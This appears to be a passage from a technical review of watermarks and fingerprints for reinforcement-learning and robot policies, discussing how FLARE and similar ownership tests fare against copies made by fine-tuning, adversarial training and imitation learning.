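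The copy of the ordinary Pong agent completely evaded detection with no loss in performance. Its agreement of 0.04 is far below what random actions would produce, probably because the masks still disrupt the source policy's choice of actions while the copy plays normally.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the best version of the copy scored higher than the source, which is why its impact is negative, and the test identified it by six votes to four. The test failed to identify the final version, which had an impact of 0.39. That is just under the limit of 0.4, so the final version is a successful evasion by Tekgul and Asokan's rule. They discuss only the best version, though a thief would normally prefer that one.

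Fingerprints from the robust source policies held up better. The masks for these policies exploit weaknesses that adversarial training did not remove, so repeating the same training is unlikely to remove them from a copy. Tekgul and Asokan conclude that FLARE is robust if the owner makes the source policy robust first. A thief might still remove the remaining weaknesses with a different or stronger method of adversarial training.

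The solution also loses part of FLARE's appeal, because the owner has to retrain the policy before release, much as with a trained-in watermark. The results for robust sources cover only copies, not policies that innocent developers trained for robustness themselves. Those policies could react to the masks as well if the same training method tends to leave the same weaknesses.

Watermarks trained into a policy don't have this weakness, because their tests don't add a disturbance to the agent's observations. Adversarial training could still remove a watermark, since it changes the weights like any other fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning and compression.

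### Copying by imitation

All the copies described so far started with the owner's weights. Someone who can't get the weights may instead train a new policy, often called the student, to imitate the owner's agent. This policy can inherit the evidence only if the evidence affects the behaviour the student learns from.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, found that copies made by imitation could match the original's normal play without reproducing a watermark trained into the original. Behzadan and Hsu's type of watermark, which they tested, shows only in states that never occur in the task, so a copy trained on ordinary play gets no examples of it. Behzadan and Hsu designed it against direct copying, not imitation.

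A mark in ordinary states could survive imitation better, because the unusual actions might appear in the student's training data. But those states may come up too rarely for the student to learn the actions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this on their 2021 watermark, arguing that imitation needs too much data and computing to be practical.

Liu and colleagues show more directly which kinds of mark a student learns. They trained students to imitate robot models that carried their keyed run-time watermark. Their test did no better than guessing on these students, with an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA. For comparison, they made a more repetitive mark that used the robot's current state to choose from a small table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed shifts to the random seed. This mark partly survived, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87.

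As a simplified example, suppose that the robot's usual command in a certain state is 1.00. The keyed watermark might change it to 1.20 on one occasion and 0.80 on another. Without the key, these changes look like ordinary noise around 1.00, so a student learns 1.00, perhaps with some random variation of its own. If a repetitive mark instead adds 0.10 every time the robot is in that state, the student learns 1.10. But a pattern regular enough for a student to learn is also easier for an outsider to find. Liu and colleagues' repetitive mark no longer looks exactly like ordinary noise, and it allows far fewer different keys. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* also relies on students learning the marked choices, which are between equally suitable agents.

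Amir and colleagues accept that imitation might remove their robot watermark, but argue that it would often not be worthwhile. A thief with a few robots, or with paid and limited access to an online service, couldn't easily collect enough examples, and the imitating policy would usually perform worse than the original. They didn't test this. The argument is reasonable for a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks, but weaker for a policy that does one simple job.

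Sun and colleagues ran a test they call knowledge distillation, which usually means training a student on another model's outputs. The detector's confidence stayed at 100%, and the success rate fell only from 96.8% to 93.2%. But their student started as an exact copy of the marked model, including its weights, so it behaved like its teacher before any training. It then trained for just 400 steps, compared with 150,000 when the owner added the mark. The experiment is therefore another case of light fine-tuning, and it doesn't show what would happen to a student that started without the marked weights. Such a student would probably not inherit the mark, because the owner changes only the training images, not the movements the student would imitate.

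Tekgul and Asokan did not test FLARE against copies made by imitation. They tried the 2020 copying method on their own agents but couldn't produce copies that played well, possibly because the original experiments had used simpler tasks. They are somewhat hopeful because another 2020 result showed that adversarial examples made with an imitated copy also misled the original if both used the same training algorithm. FLARE would need masks made with the original to mislead the copy, but not independent policies trained with the same algorithm.

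Lukas and colleagues did use fingerprints to identify imitated copies of classifiers, but only after using such copies to select the fingerprints. FLARE's procedure has no such step. There is no particular reason to expect a student trained only on normal screens to make the same mistakes as the owner's policy when a mask is applied.
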